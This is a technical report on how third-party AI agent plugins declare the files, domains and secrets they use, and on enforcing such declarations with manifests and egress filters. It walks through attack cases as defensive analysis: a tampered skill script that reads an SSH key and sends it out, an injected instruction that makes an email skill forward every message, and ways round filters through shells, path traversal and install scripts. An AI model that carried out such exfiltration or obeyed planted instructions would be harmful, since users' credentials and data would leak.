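# Typed capability declarations and declared-domain network filtering for third-party AI agent plugins

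## What can an agent plugin do today, and what must its author declare?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by reading files, running commands and calling online services, using each result to choose the next step. The application that runs the agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex or ChatGPT, is called the host. A plugin is a third-party package that extends the agent, for example by connecting it to a company's database or by giving it instructions and a script for converting images. Users install plugins from public marketplaces or directly from code repositories, often without knowing anything about the author.

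Most useful plugins need access to something outside themselves. In this report, a capability is a kind of access to a resource, such as reading a certain folder or connecting to a certain domain, not a model's skill. On a phone or in a browser, an app or extension comes with a manifest, a file that lists the capabilities it needs, and the system refuses any that aren't listed. Agent plugins largely lack this arrangement. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills, the most recent kind of plugin, from two marketplaces and found that seven in ten could do at least one consequential thing, such as run shell commands or open network connections. Only about one in eight declared any tools.

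### Three plugin formats

Three formats have shaped the field since 2023. The comparison below draws on *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis that covers all three.

| | ChatGPT Plugins (2023–24) | MCP servers (from November 2024) | Agent Skills (from October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author writes | A typed description of a web service | A program that offers typed tools | Natural-language instructions, with optional scripts |
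| Where the plugin's code runs | The provider's own servers | The user's machine or a remote server | Wherever the agent runs, often the user's machine |
| How the user approves it | Conversation by conversation | At installation; some hosts also confirm each call | Once, at installation |
| Security review before publication | Mandatory | None required by the protocol | None required by the major marketplaces |
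| Expertise needed to write one | High | Medium | Low |

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plugins in March 2023 so that its chatbot could "access up-to-date information, run computations, or use third-party services" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT plugins*, 2023). Each plugin's author supplied a manifest. Cloudflare's *OpenAI plugin support*, which documents a library that generates these manifests, shows that the main fields are the schema version, the authentication type, the interface type and the address of a fuller description in OpenAPI. OpenAPI is a standard format for listing a web service's operations and the type of each parameter. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats* quotes OpenAI as calling the model "an intelligent API caller". The model read the description, composed a matching request and sent it to the provider, whose servers carried it out.

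No plugin code ran on the user's machine, so a plugin could not open the user's files. The manifest also limited the model's requests to the operations listed in the description. Li and colleagues regard this as the only widely deployed format in which the manifest confined a plugin to a declared and reviewable set of actions. That is fair, but the manifest governed only the requests, not what a provider did with the data after receiving it. OpenAI shut the system down on April 9, 2024. Li and colleagues attribute its low adoption to the programming skill that plugin authors needed, the restriction to typed remote calls and the lack of any way to express a longer procedure.

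The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for communication between hosts and the programs that offer them tools. These programs are called MCP servers, even when they run on the user's own laptop. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated July 28, 2026, gives a tool definition seven fields: a name, a display title, a description, icons, an input schema, an output schema, and annotations. That version is still current, since Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets the next release for March 30, 2027.

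The schemas are properly typed, but they describe the conversation between the host and the server. The specification's own example is a tool called get_weather, whose input schema has one required parameter, a text string for the location. A host can check that the model has supplied a string. To answer, though, the program behind the tool presumably has to contact some weather service, and no field gives that service's address. Nor would any field change if the same program also read the user's documents folder. (MCP has something it calls "capabilities", which a server must declare, but these are features of the protocol, such as the ability to offer tools. They are not kinds of access to the user's machine.)

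The annotations come closest. There are four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an "open world" of outside entities. The last of these, openWorldHint, bears on network access, but a single yes or no cannot name a domain. It is also only the author's word. The project's maintainers, in a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol (2026), pointed out that the author of an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. The protocol therefore requires hosts to distrust annotations from servers they do not already trust. For a guarantee that a tool cannot smuggle data out, the maintainers wrote, "that's a job for network controls or sandboxing, not a boolean hint". (A sandbox is a confined environment in which a program can reach only what the operator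 lets it reach.)

A local MCP server runs with the same privileges as the host application that launches it. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires a host with one-click installation to show the user the exact, full command it will run and wait for approval. A command such as "npx" followed by a package name identifies the program but gives the user little idea of what it will do. The guidance only recommends launching the server with restricted access to files and the network, so a host that skips this step still conforms.

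Agent Skills omit most of the typed interface. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder that must contain a SKILL.md file, which has a short header followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run. Anyone who can write instructions can write a skill. Li and colleagues report that several dozen agent products have adopted the format and that marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills.

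OpenAI has revived the word "plugin" for something new, which can cause confusion. OpenAI's *Plugins*, its current developer documentation, describes bundles that can combine skills, MCP servers and an optional user interface. OpenAI reviews these before listing them, so one large directory has review again. The reviewers are still checking hints, though. Plugin authors must set the MCP hints correctly and justify each one in detail, and OpenAI names wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. Authors whose interface embeds outside web pages must also list the domains of those pages, but this requirement doesn't cover the MCP server's own connections.

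### The header of a skill, field by field

The header of SKILL.md is the only standard place for a skill's declarations. Agent Skills' *Specification*, as of October 24, 2026, defines six fields for that header.

| Field | Required? | Permitted value | What it reveals about access |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | Up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens; must match the folder's name | Nothing |
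| description | Yes | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it | Only what a reader can infer from the purpose |
| license | No | The name of a licence or of a bundled licence file | Nothing |
| compatibility | No | Up to 500 characters on the environment the skill needs | Possibly a remark about programs or network access |
| metadata | No | Any pairs of text keys and text values | Nothing with an agreed meaning |
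| allowed-tools | No | Tool names separated by spaces | Which tools the author asks the host to pre-approve |

Hosts load the name and description of every installed skill when a session starts, and the model uses the description to judge whether the skill suits the task. The user reads the same description to decide whether to install the skill. The specification's guidance to authors, which is to include keywords that help the agent recognise relevant tasks, is about the model's use of the description.

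The compatibility field records what the environment must supply for a skill to work, and the specification lists network access among its suggested contents. One of the official examples reads "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet". The field does not restrict what the skill can do, and a program cannot turn it into a list of domains because its value is free text, constrained only in length. According to the specification, most skills do not need the field.

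The allowed-tools field lists tools that the host should let the agent use without asking the user first. Its name is misleading because it suggests a limit on which tools the agent can use. The official example is "Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read", which covers git and jq, two programs run through the Bash command shell, and Read, the agent's file-reading tool. The specification describes the listed tools as "pre-approved to run", marks the field as experimental and warns that support varies between hosts. Li and colleagues treat the field as a restriction that some hosts honour and others ignore. Pandey and colleagues call it "a grant, not a restriction" and report that in at least one major agent it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools while every other tool remains callable. The specification's wording favours the second reading, so an author who leaves the field empty loses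 no access and gives up only the convenience of skipping some prompts.

Even if the field did restrict plugins, it would do so coarsely, because it names tools rather than the resources they can access. "Read" does not specify a folder, and permission to run a general-purpose shell covers nearly anything the user could do by typing commands. The field also has no entry for passwords, keys or environment variables, the named settings in which programs often keep such secrets. An author could add custom entries under metadata, and a host could agree to read them, but other hosts would not be able to interpret them. The official validation tool checks only that the header is well formed and follows the naming rules.

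These two fields have been stable. The day after the specification's release as an open standard, the programmer Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified", and quoted the same experimental label and example for allowed-tools that it carries now. A copy of Agent Skills' specification from May 2026 differs from the October text on compatibility and allowed-tools only in minor wording. Li and colleagues also mention an optional field, "context: fork", which would run a skill in a separate context, but the October text has no such field. SkDD's *Agent Skills Specification (vendored snapshot)* (2026), a third-party project's dated copy, records that the specification has no version number. If a later edition made a declaration of access mandatory, a host would therefore have no standard way to tell a skill that predates the rule from a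 newer one whose author ignored it.

### What the user approves and what the plugin receives

Li and colleagues describe the resulting problem using two sets. A is the set of actions available in the environment where the skill runs: file operations, network connections, and starting other programs. D, a subset of A, is the set of actions the skill declares, which they take to be whatever the description and the optional header fields mention. The remainder, A \ D, is everything the skill can do without having declared it. The specification doesn't require D to be complete or require a host to restrict the skill to D, so every installed skill can take any action in A \ D.

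Suppose a user installs a skill for working with PDF files. In an illustration that Li and colleagues give, the description reads, in part, "Extract text and tables from PDF files", and the instructions have the agent run a bundled script, extract.py. From the description, a reasonable user would take D to be something like this:

- read the PDF files I point to;
- write the extracted text somewhere I can find it.

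On a host without a sandbox, the script runs with the user's own privileges. A dishonest author could add a few lines to extract.py that read the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and send it to any domain on the internet. Both actions are in A and neither is in D. The agent would be unlikely to notice, because when a host runs a script, it loads only the output into the model's context, not the source code, and the output here would be correctly extracted text. Attackers have already used skills to collect SSH keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines.

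The same illustration shows how easily an honest author can leave D incomplete. Its instructions also direct the agent to download PDFs hosted on the network before processing them, but neither the description nor any optional field mentions the network. The format does not require authors to declare network access.

The user approves D, along with whatever else they read before installing, but the skill receives A. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap and identify three features that make it worse. The approval lasts, so the user is not asked again in later sessions. A single decision covers both reading one PDF and encrypting a whole disk. The approval also attaches to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its contents, so an author who changes the instructions later keeps the earlier approval.

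Pandey and colleagues point out that installing a skill doesn't raise anyone's privileges; it gives the skill authority to direct an agent that already had the access. Of the 6,309 skills they examined, half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 35% that they could read files, 31% that they could write files, 31% that they could send data over the network and 13% that they could reach credentials. In 397 skills, access to credentials was combined with a route to the network, which the altered PDF script would need. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers a program could parse, 770 declared any tools.

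These figures describe what skills could do, not actual misuse. A language model made most of these judgments by reading the skills' files, and several of the researchers work for the company that built the scanner. When the team ran nearly all of the skills once in a sandbox, it recorded shell commands in only about one in twelve, although a single run covers few of the paths a skill can take.

The size of A also depends on the host. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, where file and network isolation is optional. The gap exists outside Agent Skills too. A person who installs a local MCP server approves a command and a list of tools, but the server gets the host application's privileges unless the host confines it. In ChatGPT Plugins, the gap was small on the user's side, mainly because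 the plugin's code ran on someone else's machine.

### Two proposals for closing the gap

One response is to shrink A by putting every plugin in a sandbox, but it is hard to know how tight the sandbox should be. Blocking the network stops the honest PDF skill from downloading anything, while leaving it open lets the dishonest one send out any key it can read. Li and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a sandbox is adequate if the skill "was never required to state what it needs".

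Their remedy begins with a binding declaration. The plugin's author would list the files it reads and the network endpoints it contacts in typed fields that a program can check, and the host would make any undeclared access fail. In the notation above, the plugin could then use D and nothing else in A. In their post, the MCP maintainers draw a related distinction between hints and contracts. A hint can still be useful when some authors get it wrong. They argue that a declaration that is useful only if it is true needs to be a contract, and that a contract belongs in the part of the system that controls access. All of the fields described so far, in both MCP and Agent Skills, are hints, though allowed-tools is a partial exception because a host may act on it by dropping its prompts.

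The second proposal is to enforce the network part of such a declaration with egress filtering, which controls the traffic leaving a machine or process. The host would turn the declared domains into an allowlist and block outbound connections to any other domain. Li and colleagues consider this feasible "once a declaration binds" and expect it to impose no overhead on skills that don't need the network. If the PDF skill declared no domains, its altered script might still be able to read the SSH key, depending on how the host handled files, but its attempt to contact the attacker's server would fail.

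A skill that downloads PDFs from wherever the user asks is harder to handle, because its author cannot know the domains in advance. Li and colleagues expect the main burden of declarations to fall on skill authors, who would have to write out claims that are now implicit. They offer both ideas as directions for defence and have not built or measured either. Pandey and colleagues report that the standard's repository has at least four proposals to add header fields for such declarations, covering environment access, credentials, capabilities and required permissions. None had reached the specification by late October 2026.

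## What would a typed declaration of files, endpoints and permissions contain?

A typed declaration states what a plugin needs in fixed fields with fixed kinds of value, so a program can act on it without interpreting English. A skill's existing compatibility field, by contrast, lets an author write free text such as "access to the internet". The *AEM Manifest Schema* (Agent Extension Manifest), a draft format for skills, MCP servers and plugin bundles, is a small example of a typed declaration. Three of the six fields in its permissions block list the files the plugin may read, the files it may write and the domains it may contact. The other three take true or false for whether the plugin may connect to raw IP addresses, run a shell or start other programs. If an author omits a value, it defaults to an empty list or "false", which grants no access.

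The format's validator also rejects any field that the schema does not define. Without this check, a typing error can change what a manifest means. If an author misspells the name of the field that excludes a folder, a host that skips unknown fields will load the manifest without the exclusion. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies the same rule to capability names. Its short vocabulary includes net.egress(host), which means network access to one named host machine, and the runtime refuses to load a manifest containing a name outside the vocabulary. Adding a new kind of access requires a new version of the schema, a step that the unversioned Agent Skills specification does not yet allow for.

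Fixed fields also let a program check whether version 2 of a plugin asks for a domain that version 1 did not, or whether a manifest exceeds what a company permits. If the declaration is written in prose, a person or a language model has to judge. Pelov (2026), in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, points out that such judgments are not reproducible, because two systems enforcing the same policy can legitimately reach different conclusions about the same call. Pelov also defines what would turn a declaration into a contract: a stable identity for what the parties agreed, a defined relationship between the declaration and actual behaviour, and consequences when the two differ. Typing provides none of these, and a correctly typed manifest can still be false.

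### The fields

A file entry combines an operation with a path, or with a pattern that covers several paths. The natural operations are reading, writing and deleting, but formats define them differently. In Tank, a registry whose skill authors declare permissions in skills.json, permission to write does not include permission to read. In Codex, "write" covers reading, modifying, creating, renaming and deleting, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Users and administrators write the Codex rules, not plugin authors, but the problem of matching definitions is the same. A manifest that declares only "write" could therefore let a plugin overwrite a file it cannot read on one host, and read and delete that file on another.

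*Universal Skill Format v1.0*, a cross-platform manifest proposed by the software-security non-profit OWASP, adds a field called deny_write. The specification's example uses it to protect SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md, where agents keep standing instructions and memories. A plugin that altered one of these files could influence the agent long after the plugin's own task ended.

A network declaration must name at least a domain. Tank accepts only domain patterns and permits every port on a matching domain. A port is a number that identifies one of the services running on a machine, and encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443. OWASP's *Skill Development Best Practices* also includes the scheme, as in "network:outbound:https://api.example.com", which rules out unencrypted connections. OWASP's Universal Skill Format uses a different notation.

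NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* documents the rules an operator writes for the company's OpenShell sandbox. Each endpoint must have a port and can also have a protocol, permitted HTTP methods, URL paths and query parameters. Each entry lists the programs that may make the connection. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, would also include request rates and data types in the manifest.

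The HTTP method distinguishes a request that fetches something (GET) from one that submits something (POST). Allowing only GET requests does not prevent data theft, because a GET request can carry stolen data out in its URL. A host can check methods and paths only if it can see inside the encrypted connection, whereas it can enforce a domain rule with less access to the traffic.

A useful entry for a secret kept in an environment variable names the variable. For *AgentBound*, a permission system for MCP servers, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) asked maintainers to review proposed manifests for their own servers. One wanted a general permission to read environment variables restricted to the exact variables the server used. The AEM format has no field for secrets yet. Its planned successor would add secrets and OAuth scopes, which are the named permissions that an online account grants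 to an app.

Permission to run other programs is usually a single yes or no. The AEM format separates running a shell from starting a subprocess, since a plugin may need to launch an image converter but not a shell that can run any command. OWASP's format has a yes-or-no shell field and a list of required programs. Its example sets shell to false yet requires the command-line programs jq and curl, and it is unclear from the field notes whether the skill may start them directly.

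Some of the maintainers who replied to Bühler and colleagues suggested marking entries as required or optional. A user could then refuse an optional entry and still run the plugin with one feature missing. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, an unmet requirement neither stops a program from launching nor gives it any access, so every entry behaves as though it were optional. A manifest can also give a reason for each entry, as Tank recommends. The reason helps a person decide whether to approve the entry, but the matching program does not use it, and a dishonest author can write a convincing one.

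### Two published vocabularies

AgentBound's manifest format is called AgentManifest. Bühler and colleagues derived its vocabulary from published uses of AI agents. They extracted 16 use cases, such as education, legal drafting and robotics, from 11 papers selected through a literature search. They then broke each use case into technical actions and matched each action to the closest Android permission, such as INTERNET for retrieving a web page.

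Because MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, the team then compared the result with the consent system in macOS. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged near-duplicates, such as precise and approximate location. Finally, they added permissions for environment variables, process management and the clipboard. No use case had required these, but a system that denies everything by default has to be able to grant them.

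The published table lists 18 capabilities:

- three for files: read, write and delete;
- four for the system: reading environment variables, setting them, executing commands, and managing processes;
- three for networks: outgoing connections, incoming connections and Bluetooth;
- four for peripherals: camera, microphone, speaker and screen capture;
- four others: location, notifications, reading the clipboard and writing to it.

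The evaluation, however, counts 17 capabilities for each of 48 servers. The paper does not explain the difference, but a footnote allows an implementation to treat writing and deleting as one capability, which would account for it.

The team contacted 96 maintainers, about three quarters of whom did not reply. None of those who replied reported a capability that the vocabulary lacked. The team also had a language model write manifests for 296 popular MCP servers. Of these manifests, 83% declared outgoing network access, 80% reading environment variables, 74% reading files and 49% writing files. The peripherals rarely appeared. For most MCP servers, then, the value of a declaration depends on how precisely it can describe network destinations, variables and paths.

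AgentManifest adds that precision in a second step. The author first declares a generic capability, such as mcp.ac.network.client, which covers outgoing connections without naming a destination. When the server first runs, the host turns the generic capability into a concrete runtime permission, such as one exact URL or read-only access to one folder, and asks the user to consent. If the agent requests a runtime permission that no generic capability covers, the host aborts execution. If a server only contacts one service, its author can put that service's address in the manifest in advance. A container and a firewall then enforce the permissions.

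This division suits files well, since an author cannot know where a user keeps invoices. It suits network access less well, because the author usually knows which service the plugin calls and the user usually doesn't, yet AgentManifest lets the author leave the address out. A domain filter cannot use a manifest with only the generic entry until someone supplies the address.

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, designed a manifest for Agent Skills with a different structure. It is a list of permission entries, and the grammar gives each entry the following main parts:

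- a **capability**, such as web.post for submitting data to a website;
- an **effect**: allow, confirm (ask the user) or deny;
- a **priority**, a whole number that settles conflicts between entries;
- **constraints**, such as access only within the current workspace, permitted path prefixes, or patterns for forbidden shell commands.

The capability is the only required field in an entry, which can also include a message for people to read. An author can use the effect field to declare that the skill will sometimes need an action but that the user should see each case, which a plain list of permissions cannot express. The host combines these entries with its own defaults and the user's earlier approvals, and checks tool calls against the result.

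Pan and colleagues sorted capabilities into eight groups, including storage, code repositories, network, secrets and the "agent ecosystem", which covers calling other tools and changing the agent's own policies. To test the coverage, two annotators read 1,260 skills from a public marketplace and marked every instruction to act on a concrete resource. They found such instructions in 784 skills, and 1,407 of the 1,408 resources they recorded fitted a predefined category, though resources fit easily into categories as broad as "file" and "web".

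In their error analysis, Pan and colleagues found the vocabulary too coarse for network access. One test skill sends email through an online service, and an attacker's added instruction to forward every incoming message needed only permissions the skill had already declared. They conclude that a manifest should ideally specify domains, URLs or classes of endpoint. That would limit which services the skill could contact, but not who receives email sent through a permitted service. The grammar also accepts a bare asterisk, meaning everything, as a capability, so an author can write a valid, fully typed manifest that restricts nothing.

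| | AgentManifest | SkillGuard | Tank | AEM | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete; folder fixed at run time | Read, write, delete; optional path limits | Read and write patterns | Read and write patterns | Read, write and deny_write paths |
| Network | Outgoing or incoming; address usually fixed at run time | Kind of web action or API call | Domain patterns | Domain list; raw IP addresses off by default | Domain list; everything else denied |
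| Secrets | Environment variables; names fixed at run time | A separate group | No field | No field yet | No field |
| Other programs | Execute commands; manage processes | Shell, with forbidden command patterns | One yes or no | Separate answers for shell and subprocess | Yes or no for shell; list of required programs |

### When does a declaration cover an action?

To enforce any of these manifests, a host needs a rule for deciding whether an action falls within the declaration. Bhardwaj (2026) states such a rule formally in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*. Bhardwaj defines eight resource types (filesystem, network, environment, shell, skill invocation, clipboard, browser and database) and four access levels, ordered NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN. A capability is a pair (r, ℓ) of a resource type and an access level, and the declared set D is a set of these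 pairs.

Every action a has a required capability, req(a), which is the least that would suffice to perform it. Reading a file requires (filesystem, READ), and running a shell command requires (shell, WRITE). The host permits an action with req(a) = (r, ℓ) only if

> D contains a pair (r, ℓ′) with ℓ ≤ ℓ′.

A plugin is confined if, for every action it performs, it has declared the same type of resource at the same level or a higher one.

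Bhardwaj proves a version of this for static analysis, which examines a skill's contents without running it. If the analysis finds nothing beyond D, then every operation in the code that the analysis models stays within D. The analysis can miss addresses that a skill assembles while running. A second theorem covers enforcement at run time, but it is a specification for a future sandbox, which Bhardwaj's software does not include.

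The rule is clear and easy to compute, but its capabilities don't specify targets. For example, (filesystem, READ) covers the user's SSH key as well as an invoice, and (network, WRITE) covers every domain on the internet. To support a domain filter, each entry in D needs a pattern P for targets alongside its set of operations O. An entry covers an operation o on a target t if o is in O and t matches P. The plugin is confined if every action it performs is covered by at least one entry. Most of the practical difficulty is in matching targets to patterns.

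*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses "typed" in a stricter sense and builds the rule into the source code of the runtime. The function that carries out an agent's requests has the type

> dispatch_M : {e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ M.caps} → Result.

Here e is a structured request, cap(e) is the capability it is labelled with, and M.caps is the set of capabilities in the manifest M. The function accepts only requests whose label is in M.caps, and a type checker rejects any version of the runtime that could pass it any other request, so a programmer cannot loosen the check by accident. The guarantee covers only the label, so the type checker will not detect a request that is labelled as reading a file but also opens a connection.

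Two of the designs differ on what permissions a plugin should have when it uses other plugins. Bhardwaj requires a skill that delegates work to pass on no more authority than it holds itself, so authority cannot grow along the chain. In Tank, if skill A depends on skill B, A's effective permissions are everything that either skill declares. Tank's rule is more convenient for authors because A does not have to repeat B's needs, but adding a dependency can widen what A may do without anyone editing A's own list. Tank shows the full tree of permissions at installation and asks the user to approve new ones.

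### Paths, wildcards and subdomains

A host has to reduce a path to a standard form before comparing it with a pattern. The path invoices/../../.ssh/id_ed25519 begins with the name of a permitted folder, but each ".." means "go up one level", so it leads to an SSH key outside that folder. Tank resolves such paths before matching and refuses any access outside the project's folder. Codex and OpenShell reject rules that contain "..". A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, can also lead outside a permitted folder without any "..". Tank rejects symbolic links when it unpacks a skill, but the sandbox still has to handle links already in the user's folder or added later.

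Wildcards also differ between formats. In Tank's file paths, one asterisk matches a single level, so config/*.yaml does not match files in subfolders, while two asterisks match across levels. In OpenShell's URL paths, a single asterisk may match across slashes.

Entries can also overlap. When file rules conflict, OpenAI applies the one with the more specific path. If the paths are equally specific, "deny" overrides "write", which overrides "read". A user can therefore deny access to the whole Documents folder but allow access to one folder inside it. For domains, "deny" always takes precedence, so a user cannot block a domain's subdomains and then make an exception for one of them.

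With domains, the host has to compare whole labels, the parts between the dots. If it only checked how a name ends, notexample.com would pass for example.com. It also has to remove differences that do not matter, and Codex converts names to lower case and strips a trailing dot. The meaning of wildcards is less settled:

- In Tank, *.example.com covers api.example.com but not eu.api.example.com, which needs **.example.com.
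- In Codex, *.example.com covers subdomains, and **.example.com adds example.com itself.
- In OpenShell, a wildcard may appear only in the first label, and the host rejects *.com and a bare asterisk when it loads the policy.

Tank only advises authors against patterns as broad as *.com. The same manifest could therefore grant more or less access on a different host. A shared standard would have to define these patterns as well as the field names.

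### An example: the invoice plugin

The manifest below is for an invented plugin that reads PDF invoices from one folder, converts the amounts to euros and writes the totals to a spreadsheet. The plugin gets exchange rates from one online service, which requires a key. The manifest follows the general layout of OWASP's format and takes its endpoint fields from OpenShell. No existing host reads this exact format.

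```yaml
schema: example-manifest/1
name: invoice-totals
version: 1.0.0
purpose: Adds up PDF invoices and converts the totals to euros.

permissions:
  files:
    - path: invoices/*.pdf
      operations: [read]
      required: true
      reason: Reads the invoices to be added up.
    - path: reports/totals.xlsx
      operations: [read, write]
      required: true
      reason: Creates the spreadsheet and updates it later.

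  network:
    - scheme: https
      host: api.rates.example
      port: 443
      methods: [GET]
      path: /v1/latest
      required: false
      reason: Gets exchange rates for foreign invoices.

  secrets:
    - name: RATES_API_KEY
      send_only_to: api.rates.example
      required: false
      reason: Identifies the user to the exchange-rate service.

  shell: false
  programs: []
```

Paths are relative to the project folder, and anything not listed is refused. The exchange-rate entries are optional because a user whose invoices are all in euros doesn't need them. The send_only_to field adapts a feature of OpenShell, which can bind a credential to one endpoint and reject requests that would use it elsewhere. If one asterisk stands for one level of a path, the host would decide as follows:

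| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices/march.pdf | Allow | Matches the first file entry |
| Read invoices/2025/march.pdf | Refuse | The asterisk does not reach into subfolders |
| Read invoices/../../.ssh/id_ed25519 | Refuse | The path leads outside the folder |
| Update reports/totals.xlsx | Allow | The entry includes writing |
| Delete reports/totals.xlsx | Refuse | The entry does not include deleting |
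| GET https://api.rates.example/v1/latest | Allow | Matches every part of the network entry |
| POST to the same address | Refuse | The entry permits only GET |
| Connect to files.rates.example | Refuse | The entry names a different host |

The second row shows how a legitimate plugin can fail when its file pattern is too narrow. If a user sorts invoices into yearly folders, the plugin cannot access them until its author publishes a wider pattern.

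The coarser vocabularies would lose most of this detail. In Bhardwaj's scheme, the manifest would contain only (filesystem, WRITE), (network, READ) and (environment, READ). Since WRITE includes READ, a plugin that also read the SSH key would still count as confined. AgentManifest would list four generic capabilities and leave the folder, the spreadsheet, the address and the variable to be decided at run time.

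### Hard cases

Suppose the user now asks the invoice plugin to download an invoice from a supplier's website, whose domain the author could not have known. Declaring all domains would allow the download but make the filter useless. AgentBound instead declares outgoing access in general and has the user approve the exact URL, but the user then has to consent again every time the permissions change from one run to the next. In many cases the host could download the file with its own tool, subject to its own rules, and place it in the invoices folder, so that the plugin would not need the network and its manifest would not have to change.

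A redirect is a server reply that sends the program to a different address. If api.rates.example redirects to data.rates-cdn.example, the second connection is a separate action under the formal rule and needs its own entry. Without one, the host will refuse the connection. This is the right outcome if an attacker controls the redirect, but it also blocks the plugin when the provider has moved its data. A plugin may therefore pass all of its author's tests and fail months later. A wildcard such as *.rates.example would help only if the new address were in the same domain, and it would also allow every other subdomain.

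A start-up command such as "npx" may download the plugin's code from a public package registry before running it. If the plugin's author declares the registry's domain, the plugin can contact the registry for the whole session, though it needs to do so only once. AgentBound installs the package first and then closes the network. But package managers can run a package's own installation script, so hostile code could act while the network is still open.

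Codex's cloud version also has two phases. According to OpenAI, it installs dependencies during a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline by default. Environment secrets are available only during setup, so the agent can't access them, but they are present while dependencies are downloaded. A manifest could mark each entry "install" or "run". None of the five formats in the table has such a marker. Capabilities in Agent libOS come closer, as they can expire or run out after a fixed number of uses.

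Permission to run a shell is the most serious case, because a shell can start other programs that read files and open connections. If the invoice manifest set shell to true, the declaration would include (shell, WRITE), which Bhardwaj's rule requires for running a command. A command that used curl to send the SSH key to an attacker would then satisfy the rule, whatever the file and network entries contained. The plugin would still be formally confined, but those entries would no longer limit what it could do.

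Whether the file and network limits still mean anything depends on where the host enforces them. If the operating system applies them to the plugin and every program it starts, curl can still reach only api.rates.example. If the host checks only the agent's tool calls, it has to predict what a permitted shell command will do. SkillGuard tries to do this by using a language model to infer the lower-level capabilities a command needs. Tank describes its subprocess permission as granting access to arbitrary system commands and shows a warning at installation.

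Listing particular programs is narrower than permitting a shell, but it helps only if those programs cannot start others, and a general interpreter such as Python can. AgenticOS would offer no general shell, and its manifest would name specific operations, such as compiling, testing or applying a patch. This keeps the other entries meaningful but rules out any task the designers did not foresee.

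Command execution appeared in only a small minority of the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated for popular MCP servers, whereas half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample showed signs of it. The invoice manifest, which disables the shell, is therefore a realistic model for many MCP servers. For a large share of skills, however, a list of files and domains will provide little protection unless the host also confines any process the shell starts.

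## How are outbound connections restricted to the declared domains?

The invoice plugin's manifest permits only GET requests to https://api.rates.example/v1/latest. A filter has to distinguish these requests from anything else the plugin might send. This is hard because a connection goes through four steps, and each exposes different information.

### One connection, step by step

To connect to api.rates.example, the plugin needs the server's numeric IP address. It queries a resolver, a server that translates names into addresses under the Domain Name System (DNS). A filter can read the whole name in the query unless the plugin encrypts its lookups. Suppose the resolver returns 203.0.113.10 with a time to live (TTL) of 60 seconds, after which the plugin's computer should look up the name again.

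Next, the plugin opens a connection to port 443 at 203.0.113.10. These packets carry the address and the port but not the name.

The plugin and the service then agree on encryption keys in a handshake defined by TLS, the protocol behind "https". The plugin's opening message, the ClientHello, normally includes the domain in unencrypted form, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI), so that a machine hosting many sites can present the right certificate. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts most of the rest of the handshake, including the certificate.

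The plugin then sends its HTTP request, which contains the method (GET), the path (/v1/latest), a Host header that names the site again, and the user's RATES_API_KEY. All of this is encrypted, so a filter that cannot decrypt the traffic can measure only its amount and timing. A filter that examines only the first three steps therefore cannot enforce the manifest's restriction to GET requests on one path.

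The readable name in the handshake is also starting to disappear. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) defines an internet standard for hiding it. A company that hosts many sites publishes an encryption key. The plugin encrypts its real ClientHello with that key and wraps it in an outer one that names only the hosting company. A filter can then tell which company the plugin is contacting, but not which customer's site. Rescorla and colleagues accept that systems relying on the readable name may stop working. As workarounds, they mention switching the feature off on managed machines or intercepting and decrypting the connections.

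Encrypted DNS already hides the domain name in the lookup, and many sites share an IP address. A filter that only inspects passing traffic therefore has less and less information about which domain a plugin is contacting. This favours designs that require the plugin to give the filter a domain name before it can connect.

### Firewall rules on IP addresses

A firewall can compare every outgoing packet with a list of permitted addresses and ports. To apply a manifest, the host looks up the addresses of each declared domain and permits them. This needs no cooperation from the plugin and works for any protocol, including database connections and SSH, whether or not the traffic is encrypted.

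This approach is weak because the manifest declares domains but the firewall filters by IP address. Ramesh and Wu (2026), in *See beyond the IP and secure URLs with Google Cloud NGFW*, note that one address can host several services and that addresses can change frequently. The firewall therefore cannot distinguish between sites that share an address, and it breaks the plugin when a service moves to an unlisted address. It also cannot apply a wildcard such as *.rates.example, because an ordinary DNS lookup does not list a domain's subdomains.

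### Filtering name lookups

The host can instead run its own resolver, which answers queries for declared domains and refuses the rest. This resolver matches domain names, so it supports wildcards and still works when a domain's IP address changes. Programs that don't try to bypass it need no modification, because they use the resolver set in the operating system.

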